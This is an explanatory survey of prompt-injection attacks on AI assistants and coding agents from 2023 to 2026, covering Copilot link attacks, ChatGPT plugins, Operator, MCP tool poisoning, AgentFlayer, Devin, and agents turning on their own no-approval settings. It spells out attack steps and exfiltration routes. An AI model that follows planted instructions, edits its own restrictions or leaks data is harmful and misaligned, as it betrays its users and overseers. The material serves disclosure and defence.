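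In two attacks in 2026, the data security firm Varonis put the attacker's text in a link rather than in a message or document. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes a link to a genuine Microsoft address that opened Copilot Personal, the consumer version, with the attacker's instructions already entered. The victim only had to click once, and the attacker kept control even after the victim closed the chat. A server sent the later instructions, so nobody could learn from the link alone what the attacker was stealing, according to the Cloud Security Alliance version of Varonis' report. Microsoft patched the flaw in January, and CyberMaterial notes that it did not affect business customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot.

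Varonis' *SearchLeak*, published on 15 June 2026, describes an attack on the search function of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise that could take emails, login codes, meeting details and files. It began with one click on a Microsoft link that carried a prompt. It then exploited a race condition, a flaw that depends on the timing of two operations, in the step that cleans HTML out of Copilot's answers. Finally, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, the attacker could make Bing's servers send a request on their behalf.

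Such links get past some defences that might have helped against EchoLeak. Even a system that perfectly separated outside content from the user's instructions would accept a prompt that arrived as the user's own. Filters for suspicious web addresses were also unlikely to flag one belonging to Microsoft. SearchLeak got data out in a more familiar way, with Bing forwarding the request as Teams had in EchoLeak. Bing was already on the list of approved image sources that Ravia had published a year earlier.

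Scorers again disagreed about how serious the flaw was. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft labelled it critical but scored it 6.5, while the National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. The gap matches what the scoring formula deducts when an attack requires a click. The United Nations University counts CoSnitch, which is also set off by a single link, as the third flaw Varonis found in Copilot that year. Neither Microsoft nor Varonis knew of anyone using it before the patch.

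The leak in Copilot Cowork, an agent that carries out longer tasks with the user's Microsoft permissions, again used an image. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes an attack that starts with a poisoned skill, a set of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Cowork could send emails and Teams messages to its own user without approval. This exception seems safe because the recipient already has access to the data.

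But the messages could contain images from outside servers, which loaded when the user opened the message. Willison (2026) explains that OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service, can create download links that work without a login. The planted instructions could put such a link in an image's address, letting the attacker download the whole file. An image in a Bing Chat answer had leaked only what fitted in the address. PromptArmor reports a high success rate even with strong models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

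Cowork's approval rule checked a message's recipients but not what the message would load. PromptArmor reported another Cowork flaw on 24 June 2026, and Microsoft had mitigated it by 19 August.

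## Attacks through connected tools, from ChatGPT plugins to cloud agents

Copilot Cowork could leak a whole file because its user had given it permission to fetch files and send messages. An attacker who takes over a chatbot with no tools can only mislead the user or leak what is already in the conversation. If the chatbot has tools, planted text can also make it search a mailbox, change a setting or place an order. The service that receives the chatbot's request has trouble telling it from a genuine one, because it comes with the user's permissions. ChatGPT gained such tools in the spring of 2023, when OpenAI introduced plugins.

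### Plugins that set off other plugins

The model decided when to use a plugin. Rehberger first saw the danger when he had ChatGPT read a web page and text on the page made it search for flights through the Expedia plugin. The search did no harm, but he had not asked for it.

He then looked for a more powerful plugin and chose Zapier's, which could read a user's email, files and Slack messages. Users granted access through OAuth, a standard that lets one service act for a user on another without the user's password. In *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, published on 19 May 2023, Willison called the resulting exploit the first working demonstration he had seen of private data theft through ChatGPT plugins. Rehberger later explained the steps in Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*.

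1. The user asked ChatGPT to open a web page with WebPilot, a plugin for reading websites. The model followed instructions in the page's text.
2. ChatGPT used the Zapier plugin to fetch the user's latest email. Neither OpenAI nor Zapier required the user to approve this.
3. ChatGPT summarised the email, added the summary to an address on Rehberger's server and opened that address with WebPilot. Nothing checked whether the address contained private data.

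Rehberger called this cross plugin request forgery, after cross-site request forgery on the web. In the web version, a malicious page normally cannot read the other site's reply, so attackers mostly use the attack to change something, such as the settings of a home router. ChatGPT does read a plugin's reply, and planted text can make it pass the contents on. Rehberger therefore warned in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store* that even plugins that only read data were at risk.

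Websites can reliably defend against request forgery by putting a secret value in their own forms and rejecting any request that arrives without it. Plugins had no equivalent, because every request came from ChatGPT, whether the user or a stranger's web page had prompted it. Zapier fixed the problem by making the user confirm each action while logged in to Zapier. A plain confirmation link in the chat would not have been enough, because planted text could have made ChatGPT open the link itself.

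Rehberger wanted OpenAI to add a protection like this to ChatGPT so that each developer did not have to build one. OpenAI began requiring plugins to ask users before taking action, but did not enforce the rule consistently. Rehberger counted 445 approved plugins, of which 51 used OAuth and so probably acted on users' behalf. He tested a few of these and found more with the flaw. According to Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, one called Chat with Code let a web page make a user's private code repositories on GitHub public. He had written to OpenAI at least four times over several months and received little response. Some plugin developers did not answer.

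A Reddit user reported that ChatGPT had posted an issue (a bug report or request) on GitHub through the Chat with Code plugin, unprompted. The story reached the front page of the forum Hacker News, and a few hours later OpenAI withdrew the plugin because it didn't ask for confirmation. Other plugins still had the same flaw. The model's weakness let planted text in, but the harm came from plugins that acted without the user's confirmation, and OpenAI had left developers to fix that flaw one plugin at a time.

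### Operator and the user's logged-in accounts

In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that could use websites directly, without plugins, by controlling a web browser on OpenAI's servers. At first, it was available only to customers paying $200 a month. Users logged in to websites through Operator's browser, which stayed logged in between sessions by default. An attacker who hijacked Operator with planted text could therefore use any of those accounts.

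Rehberger had already attacked an agent of this type. In October 2024 Anthropic released a demonstration version of Claude that could operate a computer, and he got it to download a program from a web page and run it, which gave him remote control of the machine. Anthropic had warned in its instructions for the demonstration that this could happen.

OpenAI had also prepared for planted instructions. Operator's system prompt, which Rehberger extracted, told the model to ignore instructions on the screen and to ask before completing a purchase, deleting something or sending a message. On some pages the user had to watch Operator work. Operator sometimes asked for confirmation in the chat, and a separate monitor could halt the task with a warning. The warning sometimes took 20 seconds or more to appear, so Rehberger assumed other checks were running in the background.

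In a demonstration published in February 2025, Rehberger planted instructions in a GitHub issue, which strangers can post on most projects. When a user asked Operator to investigate the issue, it opened the user's account page on Hacker News, copied the private email address and entered it on a page that Rehberger controlled. The same method worked on Booking.com, where it leaked a home address and phone number. The attack relied on kinds of action that OpenAI's checks covered less closely, so Operator rarely asked for confirmation. Rehberger also tried to make Operator change settings on websites. It changed his GitHub status the first time, but asked for confirmation whenever he tried again.

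He explains in Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Operator* that both the attacks and the defences worked only some of the time. He gives no success rates, so it is unclear how often an ordinary user would have lost data. He told OpenAI about the attack about three weeks before publishing, and his demonstrations stopped working about a week before publication. OpenAI did not tell him what it had changed.

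The fault lay in the model and the broad access that the browser gave it, not in the websites, and only OpenAI could change how Operator worked. Rehberger suggested that agents could identify themselves so that websites could keep them off sensitive pages. Until then, users could limit the damage by not logging Operator in to important accounts, although this ruled out many of the tasks it was built for. OpenAI has since acknowledged that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully solved", as quoted in eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session*.

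### MCP and instructions in a tool's description

OpenAI chose which plugins to list in its store, but anyone can offer a tool that works with any assistant compatible with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. The user's app, such as a chat program or coding agent, connects to one or more MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools. Each server sends the app its tools' names, the inputs they need and a description of each in ordinary language. The app adds these descriptions to the model's input to show which tools are available. When the model calls a tool, the app passes the call to the server and adds the result to the model's input.

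The model therefore reads text written by the server's author before it uses any tool. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification*, published on 1 April 2025, gave the name "tool poisoning" to attacks that hide instructions in a tool's description.

Invariant was a Swiss company spun off from ETH Zurich in 2024. Marc Fischer was its chief executive and co-founder, according to Tech.eu's *Snyk acquires AI security pioneer Invariant Labs for a new era* (2025). The security company Snyk names Luca Beurer-Kellner and the professors Martin Vechev and Florian Tramèr as leading it with him. Fischer, Beurer-Kellner and Tramèr also helped create AgentDojo, the simulated workplace that Nasr and colleagues later used to test defences. Invariant's products helped developers observe, audit and secure agents. They included Guardrails, which checks an agent's actions against rules, and MCP-scan, which looks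 for problems in MCP connections. SiliconANGLE's *Snyk acquires Invariant Labs to expand AI agent security capabilities* (2025) reported on 24 June that Snyk had bought the company for an undisclosed price.

In Invariant's first experiment, Beurer-Kellner and Fischer made a tool that added two numbers. In its description, they also instructed the model to read two files on the user's computer and include their contents in an extra input. One file held login details for the user's other MCP servers, and the second was a private key for logging in to remote computers. They connected the tool to Cursor, a popular coding agent. Cursor's model read the files, sent their contents to the tool's server and distracted the user by explaining addition.

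Cursor asked the user to approve the tool call, but the approval window did not show the full input, so the user could not see that it included the stolen key. Cursor also did not show tool descriptions, which contained the attacker's instructions.

Beurer-Kellner (2025) answered the likely objection that users would never install such a tool by noting that a tool can be harmless when installed and change later. Invariant called this a "rug pull". It works because a server can send a new description after the user has approved the old one. The experiment is also limited because an MCP server running on the user's own computer already has access to the user's files, so a malicious one could often steal the key without involving the model.

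In Invariant's second experiment, the team connected Cursor to a trusted server that sent email and a malicious one that added numbers. The adding tool's description claimed that, for technical reasons, all email had to go to a different address. When the user asked Cursor to email someone, the message went to the attacker instead. Cursor did not need to call the adding tool, so the user could have seen only the trusted email tool running. Invariant called this shadowing. The malicious server had no access to the user's email account, so it could redirect messages only through the model.

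The email tool only carried out the request Cursor sent. Invariant blamed MCP's assumption that tool descriptions are trustworthy, and called for changes to the protocol, servers and apps. Apps such as Cursor could fix the most visible problems by showing users each tool's full description and input. They could also store a fingerprint of each approved description and ask for approval again if it changed. This would stop a rug pull, but it wouldn't protect a user who approves a long malicious description without reading it.

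### A public issue and private repositories

On 26 May 2025 Invariant reported an attack that worked through GitHub's own MCP server and did not need a malicious tool. The server lets an agent read issues, open files and propose changes. According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, it works through the user's account, so an agent can also reach that user's private repositories.

Marco Milanta and Beurer-Kellner set up a test account with a simple Pacman game in a public repository and personal projects in private ones. They posted a public issue asking for more information about the game's author. When the user asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues, it read this one and followed its instructions. It searched the private repositories and proposed a change to the public project, which anyone could read on GitHub. The proposed change revealed the names of private projects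 and the user's salary and plan to move to South America.

The model came from Anthropic's latest generation, and Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) also reports that many standard prompt injection detectors missed the attack. The user was the remaining control, because the Claude app asked for approval before each tool call by default. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner said many users choose "always allow" instead, but gave no figures. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* adds that even users who keep approvals on may eventually stop reading them carefully.

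Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, called the attack a case of the lethal trifecta, because GitHub's server gave the agent access to private data, text written by strangers and a way to send data out. The idea gives developers a defence that does not depend on recognising an attack. If an agent can read strangers' issues and publish replies but has no access to private data, an attacker who hijacks it cannot make it leak any.

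It also explains why checking tools one at a time is not enough. A user might connect one server that reads company files, another that reads web pages and a third that posts messages. Each may be safe alone, but together they make up the trifecta. The rule covers only theft, and an agent can do other damage without any private data, as Claude did when it ran Rehberger's program.

Invariant stressed that GitHub's code had no flaw and that GitHub could not solve the problem alone. The fault was in the permissions, because an agent that read text from anyone could also reach everything in the user's account. The people who set up the agent had to limit its access, either to the repositories it needed or to one repository per session. The one-repository rule would have blocked the attack whatever text the issue contained, but it would also stop a developer from asking the agent to compare two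 projects. Invariant was selling the software to enforce the rule.

Someone also suggested that GitHub's server could hide text written by anyone without permission to change the project. This would keep out strangers' instructions, but DevClass considered it crude because it would also hide useful bug reports written by the public.

### AgentFlayer and documents that search a user's files

Zenity's next presentation at Black Hat USA, in August 2025, covered flaws in several companies' agents. Bargury and his colleague Tamir Ishay Sharbat used the name AgentFlayer for attacks on ChatGPT, Copilot Studio, Salesforce Einstein, Cursor and other products, according to Zenity (2025). The attack on ChatGPT used Connectors, a new feature that let the chatbot search a user's accounts on services such as Google Drive, SharePoint and GitHub.

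The attacker hid instructions in tiny white text in a document. When a user uploaded it to ChatGPT and asked for a summary, ChatGPT searched the user's Google Drive for API keys. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* explains that ChatGPT tended to resist handling sensitive information, so the hidden text included a story about a developer facing a deadline. ChatGPT then put the keys in the address of an image. OpenAI's url_safe check blocked the researchers' first version but approved one that used an image stored on Microsoft's Azure service. Rehberger had published a description of the same gap five days before the talk.

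The image attacks of 2023 could steal only data already in the chat. With Connectors, one uploaded document could lead to the theft of data from anywhere in the user's Drive. The theft required a model that followed the planted text, a connector that could search the whole Drive when the user had asked about one file, and an image check that accepted an address it should have rejected. OpenAI was responsible for fixing all three. The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data* reports that OpenAI quickly patched the flaw Zenity demonstrated, and that the attack could not transfer whole documents. That limit would have been little help to a victim, since an API key is short enough to steal this way.

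Zenity described the attack as zero-click, although in its demonstration the user had to upload the file. According to The Decoder, an attacker could instead share the document to the user's Drive and wait until ChatGPT read it while answering an unrelated question.

Another AgentFlayer attack stole login details through Cursor. According to The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits*, the attacker's text arrived in a ticket in Jira, a program companies use to track work. A stranger might be able to create such a ticket if, for instance, a company automatically turned customers' support requests into tickets.

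In 2026 Zenity found a flaw in ChatGPT similar to request forgery on the web. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* describes AgentForger, in which a crafted ChatGPT link created a new agent in the account of an employee who clicked it. The agent could use any email, storage or chat services the employee had already connected. It checked for new orders from the attacker every five minutes, according to The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent*. Ordinary request forgery makes the victim's account perform one unwanted action, but AgentForger left behind an agent that could keep acting for the attacker. ChatGPT's tool for building agents had let a link do what should have required the user's decision, and OpenAI fixed the flaw.

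### A shared channel between ChatGPT containers

On 8 September 2026 the security company Check Point published an attack that combined prompt injection with a mistake in OpenAI's infrastructure. OffSeq's *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox* (2026) gives the title of Check Point's report. ChatGPT runs code in a container, an isolated space on OpenAI's servers. Containers belonging to different accounts could not contact each other, and they had no direct access to the internet.

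But code often needs extra software packages, so OpenAI let the containers download them from an internal store. Any container could also attach notes to a package in the store and read notes attached by others. Check Point's researchers wrote a note from one account and read it from another moments later. If the data was too long for one note, they split it into several.

TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes how an attacker could use this. The attacker left instructions in the store, then gave the victim a prompt or shared conversation that told ChatGPT to look there during its next reply. In Check Point's demonstration, ChatGPT followed the instructions, collected data from the victim's connected Gmail account and left it in the store for the attacker, while answering the victim's question as usual. The attack only worked if the victim used text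 from the attacker, but people do share prompts and conversations, and this one would have seemed to work normally.

The September attack kept the stolen emails within OpenAI's systems and never sent them to an outside web address, so OpenAI's checks on links and images could not have caught them. In March, Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) had described a separate flaw that let data leave ChatGPT's code environment for the public internet.

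As in earlier attacks, the model followed instructions in text from a stranger. The new fault was in the containers' permissions, which let them leave messages for other containers when they only needed to download software. Users could neither see the store nor change its settings, so OpenAI had to fix the flaw. It shut down the store, and the channel was closed by the time Check Point finished its report. Users can still reduce the potential harm from similar flaws by disconnecting services that ChatGPT does not need.

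### Cloud credentials from Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

Zenity found a similar combination in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service that companies use to run their own agents on Amazon Web Services (AWS). Cloud programs often need temporary credentials to use a company's other services, and they get these credentials from a metadata service at an internal address that only the machine itself can reach.

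Anyone who can make the machine fetch that address can therefore steal its credentials, which is a standard use of server-side request forgery. In 2019 an attacker used this method to steal data on about 100 million people from the American bank Capital One. Later that year, Amazon introduced a safer version of the metadata service, which requires a program to obtain a session token before asking for credentials. This blocks many attacks in which the attacker can only make a server open an address.

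AgentCore had still been using the older version. According to SC Media, Zenity found that a single prompt could make an agent request and reveal the credentials. The credentials' default permissions were much too broad, giving access to the company's other agents in the same account and region, including their source code, user sessions and stored conversations. An attacker who got one prompt to a minor customer service agent might therefore read what employees had told a more sensitive agent.

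SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock 'Agent God Mode'* explains that the default permissions also let one agent change another's memory. Greshake's team had shown in a 2023 mock-up how instructions stored in memory could bring an assistant back under an attacker's control. With these permissions, an attacker could plant such instructions in an agent that had never read the attacker's text.

Better training of the model might have made the theft less likely, but Amazon should not have made the credentials so easy to request or so powerful. Zenity reported both problems in December 2025, and by February 2026 AgentCore used only the safer metadata service. Amazon did not deal with the excessive permissions until September. In the meantime, customers could have replaced the default permissions with narrower ones, but only if they knew the defaults were dangerous. SecureW2 points out that the problem had no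 CVE, so companies that relied on CVE alerts would not have been warned.

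## Coding agents and the Month of AI Bugs

A coding agent reads a project's files, changes the code and runs commands, often on the programmer's own computer. Attackers who hijack one can already run programs, so they don't need a second flaw like the one Zenity found in Amazon's credentials service. Rehberger gave an early demonstration of the danger in October 2024, a few days after Anthropic released the version of Claude that could operate a computer.

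Rehberger set up Sliver, a tool that security testers use to control other machines over the internet, and prepared a program that would connect any computer running it to his server. He then sent Claude to a web page with planted text. His first attempts relied on Claude fetching the program with a typed command, but Claude flagged the address as untrusted. He then presented the program as a support tool, as a scammer would to a person, and Claude clicked the link in its browser. When Claude could not find the file in the download folder, it searched for it, changed its permissions so it would run, and launched it. According to Embrace The Red's *ZombAIs*, the computer then connected to Rehberger's server, and he could control it.

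Claude was cautious about one way of fetching a file but not the other, and no software outside the model checked the download or required a person's approval before the program ran. Anthropic had labelled the feature a beta and advised users to take "precautions to isolate Claude from sensitive data and actions", as quoted in TechRadar's *Claude AI and other systems could be vulnerable*. Anyone who followed this advice would have lost only a disposable machine. The advice is harder to follow with a coding agent, which is useful largely because it works where the code and passwords are.

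### Twenty-nine reports in August 2025

Rehberger first thought of publishing a month of AI flaws in 2023, when OpenAI introduced ChatGPT plugins. He did so two years later, focusing mainly on coding agents. Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025) announced more than 20 reports, and Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29. Of these, 27 concern 15 named products, 12 of which are coding agents: Codex, Cursor, Amp, Devin, OpenHands, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Google's Jules, Amazon Q Developer, Windsurf, Amazon's Kiro and Cline. The other three are ChatGPT, the general-purpose agent Manus, and an Anthropic MCP server that lets a model work with files. Of the remaining two reports, one covers research agents in general and the other demonstrates what Rehberger calls an AI virus.

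Rehberger found flaws in every coding agent he reviewed, and other people's tests suggest that this was not just because of his skill. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* cites a January 2026 analysis of 78 studies in which every coding agent tested was vulnerable and adaptive attacks succeeded more than 85% of the time.

The table groups the main findings by what the attacker gained. Several products appear more than once.

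| What planted text achieved | Products |
|---|---|
| Stole data | ChatGPT, Cursor, Devin, OpenHands, Claude Code, Jules, Amp, Amazon Q Developer, Windsurf, Cline |
| Ran commands or opened the machine to the attacker | Codex, Amp, Devin, OpenHands, GitHub Copilot, Jules, Amazon Q Developer, Kiro, Manus |
| Made the agent change its own settings | Amp, GitHub Copilot |

Some of the thefts used images, as in 2023. Cursor could display Mermaid diagrams, and a diagram could contain an image from the attacker's server. Coding agents can also leak data in ways that a chatbot can't. Claude Code asked for approval before running most commands, but it ran a few without asking, including some that look up internet addresses. A lookup sends the requested name to a server run by the domain's owner, so an attacker who owns the domain can receive a stolen password as part of the name. Anthropic had evidently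 judged these commands harmless because they change nothing on the user's machine.

Codex had the same kind of weakness as ChatGPT's link check. OpenAI's suggested list of safe domains for the agent to contact included a Microsoft domain where anyone can rent a server. In Jules, Amp and Amazon Q Developer, Rehberger could also write instructions in characters that a model reads but a screen does not show. A programmer might therefore check a bug report carefully, see nothing wrong and hand it to the agent.

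One flaw was an ordinary programming mistake. Anthropic's file server was supposed to stay inside approved folders, but it checked only whether a file's location began with the same characters as an approved folder's. Approving a folder called "notes" would therefore also allow access to a neighbouring folder called "notes-private". Another researcher, Elad Beber, reported the flaw independently.

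### Copilot's settings file

Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, keeps a project's settings in a text file. One setting, which programmers call "YOLO mode", lets GitHub Copilot run commands without asking the user. Embrace The Red's report *GitHub Copilot* describes how planted text could turn this setting on.

1. Copilot reads the planted text while working on a task and follows it. The model's training is the only control here.
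2. Copilot edits the settings file. It could write to files in the project without approval, and no rule protected the file that held its own restrictions.
3. The new setting takes effect, and Copilot stops asking before it runs commands.
4. Copilot runs whatever the attacker's text asks for, with the programmer's access to the computer.

A request for approval could have stopped the last step, but the attack had removed it two steps earlier. This flaw can be reliably fixed, unlike the model's tendency to follow planted text, because ordinary software can stop the agent from writing to a particular file. Sourcegraph's agent Amp had the same kind of flaw, which let it edit the editor's settings to give itself new commands and MCP servers. Sourcegraph fixed this too.

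Microsoft issued a fix and CVE-2025-53773 for the Copilot flaw, and Rehberger published his report on 12 August. The severity score in MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025) is 7.8, or high, based on an attack that starts on the victim's own machine and needs some action by the user. The same damage would score 9.8 if a stranger could cause it over the network with no user involved. An agent that reads strangers' text unprompted is closer to that case than the scoring system's designers could have foreseen. CISA recorded no exploitation when it assessed the flaw on 13 August.

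GitHub later published its own account of attacks on Copilot's chat extension. GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin found Claude Sonnet 4 the most resistant of the models he tried but could reliably trick it, according to The Stack. He concluded that users still had to confirm sensitive actions.

In September 2025 Rehberger found that agents could also change one another's settings. By then, according to Willison, well-designed agents could no longer edit their own. But a programmer may run Copilot and Claude Code on the same project, and each could still write to the other's settings file. Planted text could hijack one agent and make it loosen the other's restrictions, and the second agent could then loosen the first's. Rehberger called this cross-agent privilege escalation. Each vendor had protected only its own files, and no vendor controls which other agents a customer installs. The more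 general fix is to run each agent in a separate container, where it cannot reach the others' files.

### Devin and the vendors that did not reply

Devin, an agent made by Cognition, works largely unsupervised on a computer in the cloud. Rehberger spent $500 testing it and found that nothing stopped planted text from making it run commands. One of his three reports on Devin, Embrace The Red's *AI Kill Chain in Action* (2025), involves a tool that gives a program on Devin's machine a public internet address, which is useful when a customer wants to try a website Devin is building.

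In the demonstration, planted text made Devin start a small web server that offered the machine's files for download. Devin then used its own tool to make the server public, and the address leaked to the attacker. Devin took both steps without asking anyone. It also did not limit which sites the machine could contact, a restriction that would have made the address harder to send out.

Rehberger reported the flaws on 6 April 2025, and Cognition acknowledged them a few days later. He asked several times about a fix and coordinating publication but got no answer. He published his first post on Devin on 6 August, 122 days after the report. Embrace The Red's *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means* (2025) recommends blocking internet access by default, letting customers allow particular sites, and not displaying images or links from untrusted domains. These controls would also limit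 the damage if the model did something harmful without an attacker, a possibility Rehberger also raises.

Other vendors responded better. Rehberger told Sourcegraph on 14 June 2025 that Amp could leak data through images. In his demonstration, a comment in a source file led Amp to open another file containing passwords and put its contents in an image address. Sourcegraph quickly fixed the flaw. The flaws he found in Cursor and Claude Code received CVEs. But some vendors ignored his reports for months, and a few stopped replying.

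Halfway through the month, Willison (2025) noted in *The Summer of Johann* that an alarming number of vendors had let 90 or 120 days pass without a fix. He thought that in most of these cases a fix would make the product much less useful, and concluded that some of the systems were "simply insecure as designed". This explains part of the pattern. Devin, for example, would be much less useful for programming if it could not run commands and install software. But this does not excuse Cognition's silence when Rehberger asked about a fix, since the company could have told him that it had decided against a change.

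### Publishing flaws that nobody has fixed

Rehberger borrowed the format from earlier campaigns. In July 2006 H. D. Moore, who created the hacking toolkit Metasploit, published a web browser flaw every day. *Month of bugs* on Kris Yotam's wiki lists campaigns that followed, including one against Apple in January 2007 and one against the programming language PHP in March. The campaigns were contentious, partly because attackers could get working details before users had a fix. But by May 2007 ZDNet was reporting that the campaigns were getting results.

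Rehberger told each vendor about its flaws before publishing the 2025 series, and many had fixes by the time he described them. The dispute is over publishing the unfixed ones. Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025) argues that publicity holds unresponsive vendors accountable, and that vendors need to assess and fix flaws faster now that attackers also have AI. Publication also lets customers make their own decisions. For example, a company that learns how Devin can leak passwords can stop giving it important ones, whether or not Cognition fixes the flaw.

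But publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers as much as customers, and probably more, since an attacker needs to find only a few customers who missed the news. Prompt injection makes this worse. Reusing a browser flaw took some skill in 2006, but someone who can't program can adapt planted text written in plain English. A deadline also pressures vendors only if they can do something about the problem, and no vendor can make its model ignore all planted text.

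Rehberger was mostly asking for changes to ordinary software, which weakens the last objection. Cognition could have restricted Devin's internet access in 122 days without solving prompt injection. The objection about attackers is stronger, and it would favour publishing a description that lets customers judge their risk but omits the text of the working attack, as Rehberger did with the leak of ChatGPT's stored conversations.

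Some security firms add a second waiting period. Under depthfirst's *Our Approach to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a vendor has 90 days to produce a fix, after which the firm publishes regardless. If a fix arrives, the firm waits another 14 days so that users can install it. The extra 14 days matter for a tool on a programmer's computer, such as Claude Code, but make little difference for a service like Devin, where the vendor can fix every customer's copy at once.

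### Antigravity's known issues

Google released its coding tool Antigravity in November 2025, and within days several researchers reported ways to steal data through it. PromptArmor planted instructions in tiny text on a web page presented as a guide for programmers connecting to an Oracle product. Gemini, the model in Antigravity, read the page, collected login details for Amazon's cloud and samples of the user's code, and sent them out through its browser.

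Antigravity had two controls that should have helped. The first kept Gemini's file tools away from files that a project had marked as private, including the one with the login details, but Gemini read that file with a general-purpose command that the restriction did not cover. The second limited the browser to a list of approved sites, but the list included a site where anyone can create an address and see every request sent to it. Users had not chosen either setting, so Google had to fix both.

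Google had called an image leak in Antigravity intended behaviour, yet its page for bug hunters listed data theft as a known issue, along with code execution through planted text that reaches the browser agent. According to Willison, reports of either issue were therefore ineligible for a reward.

A vendor has a reasonable case for such a list. Several hunters were bound to find the same weakness at once, and paying each of them would reward speed rather than insight. The list also warns customers, though it appears on a page meant for bug hunters. But Google had released the product with these known problems and given no date for fixing them. The categories were also broad. "Data exfiltration" covered PromptArmor's route through the browser, the image leak and any route found later, so hunters had no financial reason to report new ones. Rehberger published several related flaws in Antigravity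 on 25 November, the same day Willison wrote about PromptArmor's.

Willison advised users to give coding agents only login details for test accounts with strict spending limits. This would not have prevented the theft, but the stolen details would have been worth much less.

### The normalization of deviance

Two weeks later, Rehberger's essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* offered an explanation for products like these. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined "normalization of deviance" for organisations that relax a safety rule, suffer no harm and gradually treat the relaxed rule as normal. Her best-known case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. Rehberger argues that AI companies let an unreliable model's output trigger important actions. Usually nothing goes wrong, so the companies drop human checks and confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence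 of robust security".

The comparison fits the approval prompts on coding agents well, since a programmer who has approved 200 harmless commands has little reason to read the next one. It fits less well for companies whose agents have never been attacked. Engineers working on the shuttle had seen damage to its seals on earlier flights, but these companies have only demonstrations to warn them, which they can dismiss as artificial. In *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), a paper on the August series, Rehberger adds that vendors are shifting responsibility to users, for example by recommending care instead of building isolation into the product.

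The phrase caught on, and the software writer Martin Fowler applied it in his series of notes, *Fragments* (Fowler, 2026), to AI laboratories whose models had broken out of tests of their hacking ability. In August 2026 Rehberger reported an attack that he said worked 80% of the time against Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces many of the user's approvals with an automatic check.

### Three agents on GitHub

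Aonan Guan, a security engineer, found that strangers could attack agents through GitHub even when no programmer had asked the agent to do anything. GitHub Actions runs a project's automated jobs, such as tests, when certain events occur. Many projects now use it to start an agent when someone reports a bug or proposes a change to the code. The job usually holds secrets, including the key to the paid model account and a token that gives access to the project.

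Guan began with Claude Code Security Review, Anthropic's agent for finding security flaws in proposed code changes. It put each change's title directly into the model's prompt. It also gave the model every available tool, although a reviewer mostly needs to read, and kept the secrets where the model's commands could reach them. A hostile title could therefore make Claude collect the secrets and include them in its review, which the software then posted as a public comment. GitHub carried both the attacker's instructions and the stolen data, so a filter on outside addresses would not have stopped the attack.

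Guan then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to test two more agents. Google's Gemini CLI Action, which answers bug reports, published its own key in a public comment. GitHub's Copilot Agent was harder to attack because GitHub had added three controls outside the model: a filter that hid secrets from the agent's commands, a scanner that looked for secrets in the code it submitted, and a firewall. The filter did not cover every program on the machine, the scanner recognised secrets only in their usual form, and the firewall had to let the agent send its work to GitHub. The attack also required a victim to assign the attacker's bug report to Copilot. The attacker hid the instructions in a part of the report that GitHub does not display.

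By default, GitHub withholds secrets from jobs that start when an outsider proposes a change from a separate copy of the project. Guan acknowledges this but notes that some projects override the default. He does not say how many, so the number of projects at risk from the Claude version is uncertain.

The three companies confirmed the findings but responded differently. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), a copy of Guan's post, quotes their replies.

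| Company | Payment | Reply | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $100 | Rated it 9.4 (critical), but said the agent "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection" | Blocked one command and revised the documentation |
| Google | $1,337 | Accepted the report | Added warnings to the system prompt |
| GitHub | $500 | First closed it as a known issue, later called it an "architectural limitation" | Said it was exploring further restrictions |

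Anthropic's reply is the hardest to reconcile with its payment. Guan reported the flaw in October 2025. Anthropic asked whether the attack could also steal GitHub tokens. After learning that it could, the company raised the severity from 9.3 to 9.4, and in November it paid $100. Anthropic may have meant that customers should run the agent only on changes from people they trust. That would be consistent with a critical rating if many customers also run it on changes from people they don't trust. GitHub had said it could not reproduce the attack, but it reopened the report after Guan used Copilot's own code to show that GitHub had built the filter to prevent this kind of theft.

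SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports Guan's view that neither Anthropic nor Google had fixed the underlying cause, because both agents kept the same broad access to tools. He did not attempt a complete attack on Anthropic's repaired version, so his claim that other commands would also work is a well-informed prediction. He recommends an allowlist of the few tools an agent needs.

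### Fixes without a CVE

When Guan published in April 2026, none of the three companies had issued a CVE or a public advisory for his findings. GitHub could argue that Copilot Agent needs no CVE because GitHub fixes it on its own servers. Anthropic and Google cannot argue this, because a project that uses either company's agent specifies a version and may keep it for years. Tools that find outdated software rely largely on CVEs and advisories, so they would not alert a project that uses the vulnerable version.

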